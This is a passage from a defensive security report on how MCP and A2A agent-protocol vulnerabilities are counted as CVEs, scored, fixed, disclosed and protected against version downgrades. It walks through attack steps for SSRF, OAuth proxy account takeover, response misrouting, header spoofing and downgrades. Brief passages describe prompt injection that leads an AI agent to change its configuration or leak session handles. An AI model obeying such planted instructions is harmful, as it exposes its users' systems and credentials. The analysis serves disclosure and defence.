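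MITRE's record is less useful than GitHub's. Its supplier, product and version fields all contain "n/a", and its description names version 1.18.10, which is far outside the range in GitHub's record. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added GitHub's ID to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 8 June. Five weeks later, CISA still listed exploitation as "none" in its assessment of MITRE's record.

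A product can also get another ID because its first fix was incomplete. WeKnora, a document-search framework, already had one ID for its handling of stdio commands. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-30861* (2026) records another, from March 2026, because attackers could bypass the product's list of permitted commands. In this situation, the rules let a CNA assign a new ID or keep the existing one. A new ID is probably better, since people who installed the earlier fix might otherwise think they were safe.

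### Five fixes for the same mistake

The stdio products shared an SDK function, but in 2026 five organisations made the same mistake without sharing any vulnerable code. *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists them as Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang. Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent researcher, reported all five cases.

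The flaw is server-side request forgery (SSRF). An MCP server accepts a web address or part of one from an agent and sends a request there without checking the destination. An attacker who controls the agent's input can use the server to reach systems inside the organisation's network. In May, Mohiuddin argued that the problem was structural and predicted that teams with no shared code or owner would all introduce it.

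His prediction was correct, but the counting rules still call for separate IDs because each server could have checked the address. JPMorgan's server, for example, was based on an AWS project that never fetched addresses supplied by the caller, so JPMorgan's version introduced the danger. One of its tools checked addresses against an approved list, but a similar tool accepted any address.

In July, Google assigned its own ID to a flaw in MCP Toolbox, which connects agents to databases. The toolbox followed redirects without checking their destination, as described in CVE Program's *Server-Side Request Forgery via Unrestricted HTTP Redirection in MCP Toolbox* (2026). The same product received another ID for server-side request forgery that month because a tool for fetching health records accepted an unchecked address, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-16481* (2026). Two IDs are reasonable because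 blocking bad redirects in one component would not necessarily fix the other. An ID for MCP itself would have drawn attention to the pattern, but Google's customers couldn't have used it to find out which version to install.

### Does the rule suit context injection?

A supplier's agent can block context injection by recording and checking who owns each A2A context, even though the specification doesn't clearly require this. Because A2A can be implemented securely, rule 4.2.14 calls for assigning a CVE ID to each known vulnerable agent. This applies under either reading of the disputed wording in section 13.1, since an agent that omits the ownership check is either breaking the specification or leaving out a protection it was free to add.

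Giving each vulnerable agent its own CVE ID matches the repair, because each agent's developer has to write the check, but it works much less well as a warning. A researcher who finds the gap by reading the specification has no list of vulnerable agents, so someone must test agents one by one before a CNA can assign the IDs. A2A's Python SDK probably doesn't qualify for an ID, because it relies on the developer's code to control access to contexts. CNAs also shouldn't assign IDs for products that were never publicly available, which excludes many agents that companies build for their own use. A flaw that affects many agents could therefore easily end up with no CVE ID.

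The rule depends on whether a secure implementation is possible, not on how likely developers are to produce one. An ID for the specification would alert developers who had never thought about who owns a context. But the current wording gives a CNA little room to assign an ID to the specification, since it points to separate IDs for each implementation even when the CNA is unsure whether a secure implementation is possible.

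The case for a single CVE ID is stronger for multi-hop identity loss, because developers working separately can't add the missing protection. But they could refuse to pass credentials through a chain of agents, and a CNA might consider that a secure way to use A2A. The programme could resolve this by stating that giving up a feature does not count as using it securely.

### One SDK function, two scores

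Severity scores raise a similar problem, because the same SDK function can be harmless in one product and dangerous in another. LiteLLM and Windsurf both start stdio servers from a configuration. In LiteLLM, a person with an ordinary access key could send a command to a company's server. In Windsurf, instructions on a malicious web page could make the AI change the configuration on the user's computer.

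CVSS 3.1 gives each answer a number. For an attack that stays within the vulnerable system's security boundary, the formulas are:

- Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)]
- Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI
- Base score = Impact + Exploitability, rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10. If the impact is zero, the score is zero.

CIRCL's page gives the answers for LiteLLM, and GCVE (2026) gives those for Windsurf.

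| Question | LiteLLM | Windsurf |
|---|---|---|
| Attack route (AV) | Network: 0.85 | Local: 0.55 |
| Complexity (AC) | Low: 0.77 | Low: 0.77 |
| Privileges needed (PR) | Low: 0.62 | None: 0.85 |
| User action needed (UI) | No: 0.85 | No: 0.85 |
| Loss of confidentiality (C) | High: 0.56 | Low: 0.22 |
| Loss of integrity (I) | High: 0.56 | High: 0.56 |
| Loss of availability (A) | High: 0.56 | High: 0.56 |
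| Impact | 5.87 | 5.45 |
| Exploitability | 2.84 | 2.52 |
| Base score | 8.8 | 8.0 |

Some of the difference comes from the deployments. An attacker can reach LiteLLM over a network but needs a key, while the attack on Windsurf runs on the user's machine and needs no account. The rest comes from the assessor's judgement. The low rating for Windsurf's loss of confidentiality is odd, because an attacker who can run any command could read the user's files. A high rating would raise the score from 8.0 to 8.4. However, OX's demonstration required the user to copy a prompt from the attacker's website. Counting this as a user action, with the other ratings unchanged, would instead lower the score to 7.3.

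Other records disagree even more. MITRE's record for LiteLLM scores 9.8 because the assessor assumed no login was needed, but Dholakia and Jaffer state that an attacker needed a valid key. Jaaz scores only 7.3, although it allows commands over the network without a login. Its assessor rated all three kinds of damage as low, even though the description lists full compromise as a possible result. High ratings would raise its score to 9.8 too. A company that fixes the highest-scoring flaws first might therefore patch these products in the wrong order.

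A score for the SDK alone would be even more misleading. A developer who configures a server on their own laptop gains no new access, so the impact and the score are both zero. Any other score requires an assumption about who can change the configuration.

CVE records can state that assumption. The format has a field for the scenario in which a score applies, and the trial rules for AI companies recommend using it or a similar field to record how people deploy the software. A record could give one score for a server open to strangers and another for a code editor, but Google's record for its SSRF flaw has only one, labelled "GENERAL". A record's description can also state conditions. Averlon's *CVE-2026-9739* reproduces a record for a different flaw in Google's MCP Toolbox, which affects users who connect through an older transport in MCP's 2024-11-05 revision. Users of other revisions can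 tell that the record probably doesn't concern them.

### One ID for the design or many for products

A single CVE ID is much easier to search for than several. A security team that heard about Rapid Reset could search its suppliers' advisories for one ID, while a team that heard about OX's findings needed at least 12 and would still have missed LangFlow. A single record can also warn developers who wrote their own software from the specification, before anyone has tested that software.

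Scanners work better with records for individual products than with records for a protocol, provided someone fills them in properly. GitHub's record for LiteLLM lets a scanner compare the installed version with an exact range of affected versions. A record for "MCP" would match almost every agent in a company, including those that only the company's own developers can configure. Staff who saw hundreds of the resulting alerts would soon learn to ignore them.

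Siemens' *Missing Authentication Vulnerability in Node-RED on SIMATIC IoT2050 with Industrial OS* describes a system, introduced in April 2026, that lets a supplier add information about its own product to the CVE record for a flaw in a dependency. One record could then list several suppliers' fixed versions. But the system's pilot accepted only suppliers that were already CNAs, according to CVE Board minutes. A volunteer with a small MCP server would probably be left out unless a larger organisation could add the information.

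Accountability is a stronger argument for product IDs than OX's account suggests. An ID for the design would put public pressure on MCP's maintainers, but it would also let the makers of LiteLLM or Jaaz present their own decisions as someone else's flaw. A product ID shows customers who has to act. But with only product IDs, the maintainers of a design that leads dozens of teams into the same mistake may have no record against their own project. CNAs can reduce this problem by explaining how the IDs are related and linking each record to the same account of the cause. MITRE's LiteLLM record has faults, but it does link to OX's advisory.

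Separate IDs also create more work for a system that is already under strain. Epoch AI found that the number of high- and critical-severity CVEs in June 2026 was more than 3.5 times the monthly record from before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find vulnerabilities by itself. In a message to a security mailing list, Bull (2026) reported that GitHub staff said May had been their busiest month and that they had a backlog. If a protocol flaw affected 1% of the 70,000 potential MCP servers that Bucknall and colleagues cite, and each affected server had its own codebase, the rule would require 700 IDs.

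Separate IDs were still the right choice for the stdio products, because each owner had a different fix to make. IDs for individual agents are not enough for context injection, so A2A's maintainers could also publish one notice about the gap in the specification, even without a CVE ID. CNAs could then link to it whenever they assign an ID to a vulnerable agent. A single CVE ID makes most sense when no implementer can fix the problem alone, since CNAs would otherwise be telling many customers, in separate records, to wait for the same change.

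## Writing and publishing the fix

A CVE record usually lists the version customers should install, so someone has to produce that version. When the flaw involves a protocol, the maintainers first have to decide whether to change the specification, the SDK's normal behaviour, its developer settings, or only the documentation.

### Four kinds of repair

| Repair | When it is enough | Who still has to act |
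|---|---|---|
| New mandatory text in the specification | Separate programs must all behave the same way, or the present text allows something unsafe | Everyone who implements the protocol |
| Safer SDK default | The SDK can recognise the danger by itself, and few programs need the old behaviour | Developers must install the new version |
| Optional setting | The right value depends on the application | Developers must install the new version and choose a value |
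| Documented warning | Only the developer can tell whether a particular use is safe | Developers must find the warning and check their own code |

Many flaws need more than one of these. Suppose a company's login service issues OAuth access tokens for its payroll system, its calendar and an MCP server. Each token should work with only one of the three, called its audience. If the MCP server accepts any valid token, someone who obtains a calendar token can also use the server's tools.

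The June 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) required clients to specify which server they want a token for, in a standard field called a resource indicator, to stop malicious servers from obtaining tokens. No SDK could have made this change alone, because the client, the login service and the server all have to treat the field in the same way. The revision also banned token passthrough, in which a server accepts a token without checking that the token was meant for it and then passes it on to another service.

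The new text did not make servers check anything. The official TypeScript SDK had no built-in audience check until October 2026, more than 15 months later, and the check is off unless the developer turns it on. *Require authorization*, a page in Model Context Protocol's documentation for the SDK, helps explain why the check is off by default. The developer writes the function that reads each token, and that function must report the audience to the SDK. If the SDK turned the check on for everyone, servers whose function did not report an audience would reject every request.

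### When the proposed text reveals the flaw

Implementers need to read and comment on a change to an open specification before they implement it, but attackers can also read a public proposal to add a missing check and learn what current software lacks.

When an MCP client needs to log in to a remote server, it asks that server which login service to use. A malicious server can send the user to a genuine login page and have the client send the resulting credentials to the attacker. In a public issue in the specification's repository, someone had already asked the maintainers to make clients check the identity of the login service, known as the issuer. In *MCP OAuth Metadata Bypass*, the security researcher Belt describes reporting the attack to Anthropic in early 2026. Anthropic agreed that the attack would work but closed the report as a duplicate of the public issue. There was no embargo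 and no patch, so Belt published the details.

The July 2026 revision adopted a version of the rule. According to Model Context Protocol, the revision requires clients to check the issuer's name if the login service includes it in its response, but only recommends that login services include the name. The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026) reports that the Python SDK's maintainers released their own issuer checks on 7 September, fixing a closely related flaw that the security firm Cycode had found.

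Keeping the issue private would probably have achieved little, since OAuth specialists already knew this type of attack well. The delay is harder to defend because, as Belt points out, clients were already supposed to compare the issuer's name with the address they had used to look it up, under an existing internet standard. The SDK teams could have added that comparison without any new text from MCP. Maintainers can often avoid the problem of public proposals by first releasing whatever protection the current rules allow and publishing the new text afterwards.

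Sometimes nobody can be safe until the specification changes. The maintainers can then draft the change in a private advisory with the SDK teams and the developers of the main hosts, and publish the proposal on the same day as the updated SDKs. But fewer people examine the rule before it becomes mandatory, and a mistake in a MUST is hard to reverse. Disguising the change as routine tidying is worse, because readers can still see the missing check from the new text, and implementers have no reason to hurry.

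If the proposal needs help from too many people to be drafted privately, the maintainers can publish it with a temporary defence. This defence may be very limited. For older versions of the Python SDK, the only defence was to avoid untrusted servers.

Releasing a fix before its advisory can also reveal the flaw. The TypeScript SDK's maintainers released several fixes on 2 October 2026, 18 days before they published the advisories. The official release notes, which Releasebot's *MCP TypeScript SDK Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reproduces, described a limit on redirects, a new token check and a ban on sharing one server between requests, listing them as upgrade notes and new options. This gave attackers the same kind of head start as the early release of the Rust SDK's DNS rebinding fix.

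### The TypeScript advisories of October 2026

On 20 October, the maintainers published five advisories for the TypeScript SDK. KIberblick's *MCP-SDK* (2026), an article on a German site about AI, compares them and warns developers that updating alone is enough for only two. The SDK's older 1.x line is a single package called `sdk`, and its newer 2.x line has separate `server` and `client` packages.

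| CVE ID and severity | Flaw | Affected versions | Fixed version | Is updating enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-111770, high | One client can receive another's answer | `server` 2.0.0 to 2.2.0 | `server` 2.3.0 | No, the developer must change the server's code |
| CVE-2026-111771, medium | The server accepts tokens issued for another service | `sdk` 1.6.0 to 1.31.0, `server` 2.0.0 to 2.2.0 | `sdk` 1.32.0, `server` 2.3.0 | No, the developer must turn on the check |
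| CVE-2026-111768, high | One request can use up the server's memory | `sdk` 1.3.0 to 1.31.0, `server` 2.0.0 to 2.2.0 | `sdk` 1.32.0, `server` 2.3.0 | No, the developer must set a limit |
| CVE-2026-111769, medium | The client sends private data to another website after a redirect | `sdk` up to 1.31.0, `client` 2.0.0 to 2.2.0 | `sdk` 1.32.0, `client` 2.3.0 | Yes |
| CVE-2026-111767, high | Experimental tasks are not tied to the session that created them | `sdk` 1.24.0 to 1.31.0, if the server uses `taskStore` | `sdk` 1.32.0 | Yes |

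Servers that use only stdio are not vulnerable to any of these.

A safer default works well when developers who need the old behaviour can easily restore it, as with the fix for the redirect flaw. A web server can answer a request by telling the client to try a different address. The SDK's client followed these redirects to any website and sent its custom headers there, including API keys. With some types of redirect, it also sent the request body, which could contain OAuth secrets. The fixed client follows a redirect only if it stays on the same site. Developers can restore the old behaviour with one setting, and everyone else is protected from the flaw once they update. The Python SDK had the same flaw, according to GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mcp package* (2026).

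### How an answer reaches the wrong client

The most serious of the five flaws needs no attacker. It can happen when two ordinary customers use a server at the same moment. MCP's maintainers had already described the cause in detail in February 2026, in an advisory about the 1.x line that GCVE's *GHSA-345P-7CG4-V4C7* (2026) reproduces. In the simplest case, the developer's code creates one transport object when the server starts and uses it for every client. Then:

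1. Client A sends a request. Each client built with the SDK numbers its own requests 0, 1, 2 and so on, and this one is number 5.
2. The transport records that the answer to request 5 should go to Client A's connection.
3. Before the answer is ready, Client B sends its own request number 5.
4. The transport replaces the earlier record. The answer to request 5 should now go to Client B's connection.
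5. The server finishes Client A's request, looks up number 5 and sends the answer to Client B.
6. Client B is waiting for an answer with that number, so it accepts the data as its own.

Depending on the tool, Client B might receive a customer's records or an internal document. Sharing the server object instead of the transport causes similar errors, such as a progress message or a request for user input going to the wrong person.

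Developers had a good reason to write their code this way, since until the fix, the official examples for four packages that connect the SDK to web frameworks and to Node.js created one shared object at startup. The mistake is also hard to notice in testing because it never shows up with a single client. Once the server is public, the first sign might be an occasional request that times out.

The maintainers had fixed this mistake in the 1.x line in February, with version 1.26.0, but versions 2.0.0 to 2.2.0 still contained it. A fix needs a permanent test that developers run against every later line of the software. A test in which two clients send the same request number would probably have caught the problem before the release of 2.0.0. A fix also needs a search of the documentation for unsafe examples, because developers will keep copying them after the library has changed.

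### A fix that stops the server

After the update to version 2.3.0, the SDK no longer allows these objects to be shared. Connecting the same server a second time fails with the error `ALREADY_CONNECTED`, and a stateless transport rejects its second request. A vulnerable server therefore stops working properly until its developer rewrites the code that creates the objects.

The maintainers broke these servers deliberately, to turn "silent data misrouting into immediate, actionable errors", according to the February advisory. An error is inconvenient, but it does not show one customer's data to another. The SDK could not create a new server for each request automatically, because only the developer's code knows which tools to add to it. According to the release notes, creating a server now has little overhead, so developers have less reason to share one.

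Breaking a server is still risky. The change came in a minor release, and many projects install minor releases automatically, assuming nothing will break. A team whose service fails may go back to the old version and forget to update again, which restores the leak. The advisory reduces this risk by offering three ways to rewrite the code that also work on the old versions, so a team can change its code first and update later without interruption.

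The February fix also took time to reach other packages. mcp-handler, which is built on the TypeScript SDK, accepted vulnerable versions of the SDK until its own version 1.1.0. GitLab's notice about this, *GHSA-w2fm-25vw-vh7f* (2026), is dated 1 April, eight weeks after the SDK's advisory. It stresses that the cause was in the SDK, but developers who knew only of mcp-handler still needed the notice.

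### Settings that developers must turn on

The token and memory flaws need action for a different reason. In both cases, the SDK lacks information that only the developer has.

For tokens, the developer has to set `expectedResource`, which sets the audience the SDK requires, and also make the token-reading function report each token's audience. If the developer makes only the first change, the server will reject every request, so the mistake is easy to notice. A less obvious failure can occur on servers built with the web framework Express. The SDK's documentation warns that version 2.0.1 of its Express package does not pass the setting on, so if the developer updates only the main package, the server does not check the audience. TypeScript normally reports the setting as an error in that case, but a project written in plain JavaScript would get no such error.

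The memory flaw comes from requests with a very large number of small items. One such request could crash the server even within the default size limit of 4 MiB, and the sender did not need to log in. The new `maxToolInputElements` setting limits the number of items, but it is also off by default, so a developer who updates and does nothing else remains exposed. The maintainers could not know how much data each tool legitimately needs, but they could perhaps have set a generous default limit that stopped the worst requests and affected very few real tools.

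The Python SDK's September fix had the same weakness. For two kinds of automated login, "upgrading changes nothing until you also pass issuer=", according to the advisory as quoted by The Hacker News. The issuer setting names the expected login service. Version 1.30.0 gives a warning if the setting is missing, but Python hides warnings of that type by default.

These settings avoid breaking existing programs but leave the least attentive developers unprotected. A compromise is to require the setting in new projects and exempt existing ones for a while. The SDK's example code can also include it, as the TypeScript documentation now does with `expectedResource`. Because the old examples spread so widely, this may protect more servers than the advisory does.

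### Replacing dynamic client registration

MCP's rules for identifying clients took longer to fix because the change involved login services that the maintainers do not control. Normally, a developer registers an application with an OAuth login service by hand and receives a client ID, which the application presents whenever a user logs in. This works badly for MCP because a user may connect a client to a server that the client's developers have never heard of, and that server may use a login service they don't know either.

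MCP's first authorisation rules, published in March 2025, used dynamic client registration. The client sends its name and other details to the login service, which immediately creates a client ID. This is convenient, but it lets any program register under almost any name, and some large login services, including Microsoft's Entra ID, do not offer it.

Many developers got around this by making their MCP server a proxy, which acts as a login service for MCP clients and passes the users on to the real one. Obsidian Security's *When MCP Meets OAuth* explains that such a proxy uses a single client ID with the real login service, so the service cannot distinguish one MCP client from another. An attacker can take advantage of this:

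1. A user logs in through the proxy with an honest client. The real login service remembers that the user approved the shared client ID.
2. The attacker registers a client with the proxy and gives a return address that the attacker controls.
3. The attacker sends the user a link that starts a login for this new client.
4. The real login service recognises the shared client ID and may skip the approval page.
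5. The proxy sends the login code to the attacker's return address, and the attacker uses it to act as the user.

Obsidian Security found one-click account takeovers in the remote MCP servers of several well-known organisations. GitLab's *GHSA-c2jp-c369-7pvx* (2025) records a related flaw in FastMCP, which affected developers who used it with services such as Entra ID. A proxy can defend its users by showing them its own approval page for each new client, but Model Context Protocol warns that the page is useless if the proxy stores the approval before the user has given it.

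In November 2025, MCP began to recommend a different method, Client ID Metadata Documents (Dhamsania, 2026, *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*). In this method, the client ID is a web address where the client's developer publishes a document with the client's name and permitted return addresses. The login service fetches the document when the client first appears. To pose as a well-known web client, an attacker would have to control that client's website.

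The new method is better but still has weaknesses. A desktop program often receives its login code at a local address that other programs on the same computer may also be able to use, so the document proves less about desktop clients. The login service also has to fetch an address a stranger supplied, which exposes it to the SSRF attacks that Mohiuddin found in MCP servers.

MCP deprecated dynamic registration in July 2026 but kept it for login services that do not support the new documents, because removing it at once would have locked users out of working servers. Client developers therefore have to maintain two methods, and MCP's maintainers have to keep improving one that they advise against. The same revision, for example, adds a rule about what clients must state when they register dynamically. The security risk falls mainly on login services that still accept dynamic registration,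 because strangers can register there even after every legitimate client has switched. Bucknall and colleagues note more generally that continuing to support insecure older systems can create new ways to attack.

The fallback doesn't help companies whose login service supports neither method. Their developers still need a proxy, with the same risks as before.

### New risks in the July 2026 revision

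A repair can also move a risk to someone else. Before July 2026, an MCP server could keep a session for each client, using an identifier in an HTTP header to recognise it. This caused flaws, such as one in older versions of the Python SDK that let anyone who learned a session's identifier send messages in that session, even while logged in as a different user. The July revision removed sessions from the protocol. A server that needs to remember something between calls, such as the contents of a shopping basket, now gives the client a label called a handle, and the client returns it as an ordinary tool argument.

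Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, objects that anyone who can read or insert text in the conversation can now access the handle. In the old design, the language model did not need to see the session identifier, which was sent in a header. Now the model reads the handle and writes it into the next call, so instructions hidden in a web page could make it reveal the handle or replace it with another.

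A stolen handle is a valid credential, as Kale calls it, only if the server accepts it from anyone. If the server ties each handle to the account that created it, a thief with a different account cannot use it. An attacker also cannot plant their own handle in a victim's conversation, because the server will refuse it. Lotfi and colleagues proposed much the same check for A2A contexts. MCP leaves the check to each server's developer, which is Kale's main complaint.

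When the Python SDK's maintainers fixed the session flaw, they made the SDK compare the identity in each request with the identity that had started the session. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-52869* repeats their warning that, in hosted services where many people share one OAuth client, the fix keeps those people's sessions separate only if the developer's code passes the SDK the identity of the person each token belongs to. Developers who tie handles to accounts will also have to distinguish between people who share a client.

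The revision also requires clients to copy the names of the method and the tool from the message body into HTTP headers, so that intermediaries can route requests without reading the body. SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026) summarises a report by the internet company Akamai, which warned a month before the release that the two copies might not match. Suppose a company's gateway lets staff call `read_invoice` but not `delete_invoice`. An attacker sends a request with `read_invoice` in the header and `delete_invoice` in the body. The gateway checks only the header and approves the request, but the server follows the body and deletes the invoice.

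The revision deals with this by having the server compare the two and return a `HeaderMismatch` error if they differ. Comparing numbers is tricky because a header is text, so 42 might appear as "42" in one place and "42.0" in the other. Model Context Protocol recommends comparing whole numbers by value, and the revision does not allow servers to copy parameters of the general number type into headers. The TypeScript SDK accepted such parameters until version 2.4.0, released on 23 October, because an older conformance test had required it.

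A gateway can rely on the header only if the server behind it compares the header with the body. A server that supports only an older revision will ignore the header and act on the body, so the gateway should read the body itself or refuse such requests.

Akamai also warned that headers can expose secrets. A server may ask clients to copy chosen tool arguments into headers, where proxies and logging systems can record them. No comparison will prevent this, so the server's developer has to avoid choosing arguments that might contain passwords or personal data.

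Akamai's report came out before the revision, so it describes possible attacks rather than incidents. Going back to sessions would bring back their flaws. The sensible response is to provide the missing checks as SDK functions, so that developers do not each have to write their own.

### What a protocol advisory should contain

The February advisory about mixed-up answers is a good model. It separates two related mistakes, explains the conditions for each, and lists six common ways of setting up a server, so that developers can find their own and see whether they are safe. It also gives code for those who cannot update immediately. An advisory for a protocol flaw needs some further information:

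- **Where the fault is.** The advisory should identify the layer at fault, the revisions concerned and, if the specification is to blame, the exact sentence that has to change. Developers who use no SDK can then check their own code, with a test for the flaw to help them.
- **The state of each official SDK.** A list of fixed versions should include the SDKs that are safe and those still waiting for a fix, because silence about an SDK could mean either.
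- **What to do besides updating.** This includes any setting to turn on, any code to change and any related package to update at the same time. If the fix will stop some servers from working, developers need to know before they install it.
- **What to clean up.** A new version does not cancel stolen credentials. Users of the Python SDK had to clear their stored client registrations once, because the old ones were not tied to a login service. If a client might have connected to an untrusted server, they also had to change its secret and revoke its tokens.
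- **How severity depends on the set-up.** The Python advisory did this with two scores, 7.5 for automated logins and 6.5 for logins in which a person has to take part.

The extra steps belong at the top of the advisory, in the same sentence as the fixed version, because many people will never read further. Security scanners usually check only the version number, so they would report a server running version 2.3.0 as fixed for CVE-2026-111771 even if nobody had turned on the token check.

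## Moving to a fixed version without allowing downgrades

An advisory lists package versions, such as version 2.3.0 of the TypeScript SDK's `server` package. When two programs connect, they exchange a separate label for the protocol revision they will follow. If the maintainers fixed a flaw by changing the specification, users are protected only when both programs follow the fixed revision. Most software will keep supporting the old revision for months or years, so two up-to-date programs can still end up using the old one.

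### What a version label shows

An implementer needs to know whether two programs can communicate and whether the revision they share has a known flaw. The version labels in MCP and A2A show only whether the programs are compatible.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) labels each version with the date of the last change that broke compatibility. The current version may still receive compatible improvements, and these don't change its date. Suppose the maintainers add a rule that servers must reject a dangerous kind of web address that no legitimate client sends. The rule wouldn't break compatibility, so the label would stay at 2026-07-28. A server built before the rule and a server that follows it would then report the same label, although only the second has the protection.

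A2A uses a major and a minor number, as in 1.0. The specification also has patch numbers, but A2A forbids clients and servers from considering them during negotiation, so a fix published as 1.0.1 would be just as invisible there.

SEP-1400 is a proposal to move MCP to semantic versioning, which uses major, minor and patch numbers. *Semver Rules for Protocols*, an RFC from the Aries digital identity project, shows how this works for a protocol. Adding a message type raises the minor number, while removing a field or making an optional one compulsory raises the major number.

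The best argument for the change is that MCP's version dates don't show how much each revision changes. Model Context Protocol's *Protocol versions*, a page for the TypeScript SDK, groups all the revisions from 2024-10-07 to 2025-11-25 into one "era" because they open a connection in the same way, and starts a new era with 2026-07-28. These eras are effectively major versions, but developers have to learn them from the documentation.

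Dates also have the advantage of showing how old a revision is and sorting correctly as plain text. If the format changed, programs that rely on this sorting would treat "2.0" as older than "2025-11-25". Semantic versioning could also make some security fixes harder to publish. Under the Aries rules, making an optional control mandatory requires a new major version, so maintainers might be tempted to wait or to recommend the control instead of requiring it.

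Semantic versioning would describe compatibility better, but it would not show which versions are flawed, since version 1.3 could be fully compatible with 1.2 and share its worst flaw. A public list of revisions and their known flaws would provide that information under either scheme.

### Negotiation in MCP

Version negotiation is the exchange by which two parties settle on a revision that both support. Up to the November 2025 revision, MCP did this once, at the start of a connection:

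1. The client sends an `initialize` request naming a revision, such as 2025-11-25.
2. A server that supports this revision replies with the same date. Any other server replies with a revision it does support.
3. The client continues with the revision offered or closes the connection. Model Context Protocol's *Protocol versions*, a page for the PHP SDK, stresses that a counter-offer is not an error.
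4. Both sides use the chosen revision from then on.

The July 2026 revision has no opening handshake. Model Context Protocol's *Versioning and Compatibility* sets out the new procedure:

1. The client states its revision in every request and, over HTTP, repeats it in a header.
2. A server that supports the revision answers the request.
3. A server that does not must return an `UnsupportedProtocolVersionError` with a list of the revisions it supports.
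4. The client picks a revision from the list and tries again, or tells the user that none will work.

A client can also ask for the list in advance with a request called `server/discover`, which every server must support.

Software that supports only the new procedure is called modern, software that supports only the handshake is called legacy, and software that supports both is called dual-era.

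| | Legacy server | Dual-era server | Modern server |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Legacy client** | Old rules | Old rules | Fails |
| **Dual-era client** | Old rules | New rules | New rules |
| **Modern client** | Fails | New rules | New rules |

A dual-era client must determine whether a server is modern or legacy. Over HTTP, it first sends a modern request. If it gets back an error that only a modern server would send, it keeps using the new rules. If it gets a 4xx error without such a message, it treats the server as legacy and sends `initialize`. Over stdio, it sends `server/discover` and treats the server as legacy if it gets an unfamiliar error or no response.

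Old servers cannot indicate their age in a format invented after them, so some guessing is unavoidable. The client infers that a server is old when it gets no proper answer, but this can have several other causes, such as a modern server that returns nonstandard errors. Sanity's *Standard protocol negotiation errors* (2026) records that on 12 August, two weeks after the new revision came out, the content-management company changed its MCP server to return the standard error.

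The TypeScript SDK has stricter rules for what counts as evidence of an older server. A failed login, a server crash or no response over HTTP makes the connection fail instead of sending the client back to the old handshake. However, Model Context Protocol states that the SDK's client uses the old handshake by default and does not check for a newer version. The SDK's HTTP server also accepts old clients by default. Two programs built on the current SDK will therefore use the 2025 rules, even without an attacker, unless the client's developer changes a setting.

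### Negotiation in A2A

In A2A, the agent card lists interfaces in order of preference, each with an address, a message format and a protocol version. Before sending any work, the client chooses the first interface it can use. It then sends its request with a header such as `A2A-Version: 1.0`, and the agent must follow the rules of that version or return a `VersionNotSupportedError`.

If the header is missing or empty, the agent must assume version 0.3, because 0.3 clients do not have to send it. ADK-Rust's *adk-server 0.8.4*, an independent A2A server, supports both versions and follows this rule. The rule keeps old clients working, but it also means that if a developer forgets the header, the agent applies the oldest rules it supports.

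*The A2A 1.0 Milestone*, a post on Google's developer forum, tested six combinations of old and new software built with the Python SDK. Only one failed, a 0.3 client calling a 1.0 server. The SDK leaves support for 0.3 clients off by default, and the client could not read the new agent card. With support turned on, the same client worked.

In the opposite case, a 1.0 client communicated with a 0.3 server without any special setting. This is convenient, but A2A advises against this kind of automatic fallback for clients that need the latest features, because they could silently lose functions. The advice is about features, but a client can lose a security fix in the same way. A2A is stricter about extensions, the optional additions to the protocol, and forbids agents from automatically falling back to an earlier version of one.

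### A downgrade, step by step

A downgrade attack makes two parties use an older, weaker revision than they could. Suppose a company's assistant is a dual-era client and its invoice server supports both of MCP's eras. Their messages pass through a gateway that decrypts them, and an attacker has taken over the gateway:

1. The assistant sends a modern request, labelled 2026-07-28.
2. The attacker does not pass it on, and replies with "400 Bad Request" and an empty body.
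3. The assistant finds no modern error in the reply, decides that the server is legacy and sends `initialize` for 2025-11-25.
4. The attacker passes this request on unchanged.
5. The server accepts the handshake, as it would from any old client.

Neither program reports an error, but the connection has a session identifier again, with the same risks as before. The server also does not have to check that the header and body name the same tool.

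An attacker who controls the gateway can already read and change the messages, so the downgrade matters mostly because it can last after the attack ends. Model Context Protocol recommends that clients remember whether a server is modern or legacy, and lets them keep that record after a restart. The assistant may therefore go on using the old revision after the company has cleaned up the gateway. The TypeScript SDK's documentation warns about this. If a client wrongly remembers a server as modern, its next request fails visibly, but if it wrongly remembers the server as legacy, everything seems to work.

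The attack works only if the client can fall back, the server still accepts the old revision, the old revision is weaker in some way that matters, and the attacker can forge a reply. HTTPS normally prevents forgery. Somebody on the same café Wi-Fi can cut the connection but cannot insert a fake "400", and the TypeScript SDK treats a cut HTTP connection as a failure. A badly configured firewall inside the company could cause the same downgrade by accident if it blocked unfamiliar requests with its own "400" page.

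An attacker who runs one end of the connection can select the old revision without tampering with the negotiation, so protecting the negotiation does not help. A malicious client can open with `initialize`, and any dual-era server will apply the old rules. A malicious server can pretend to support only the old revision. The honest side has to refuse the old revision or apply the fix under both. SDK teams can often do the latter. For example, a client can check a login service's identity under either revision because the check needs no new MCP message.

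In A2A, an attacker who deleted the version header would probably just break the request. Version 1.0 renamed the operations and changed the message format, so an agent reading a 1.0 message by the 0.3 rules would most likely return an error. The attacker would have a better chance of forcing a downgrade by removing the 1.0 interface from the agent card, because the client would then choose 0.3 by itself.

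A signature on the card exposes this change because it covers the list of interfaces. But signing is optional, so the attacker can delete the signature too, and a client that accepts unsigned cards will accept the altered one. The attacker could also replay an old card. If a future A2A 1.1 fixes a flaw, a card that an agent signed when it supported only 1.0 would still have a valid signature. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* lists no issue or expiry date among the card's fields, so the client cannot detect that the card is out of date.

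The attacker would still have to get the old card to the client. HTTPS protects a card that the client fetches from the agent's own website, but clients can also get cards from catalogues run by other people. Old cards can remain there even without an attack. Google's Gemini Enterprise, for example, stores its own copy of each card, and *The A2A 1.0 Milestone* warns developers to update that copy after an upgrade.

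### POODLE and the protections in TLS

Transport Layer Security (TLS), the encryption protocol used by HTTPS, had a very similar problem. In October 2014, Bodo Möller, Thai Duong and Krzysztof Kotowicz of Google published POODLE, an attack on SSL 3.0, the 1996 predecessor of TLS.

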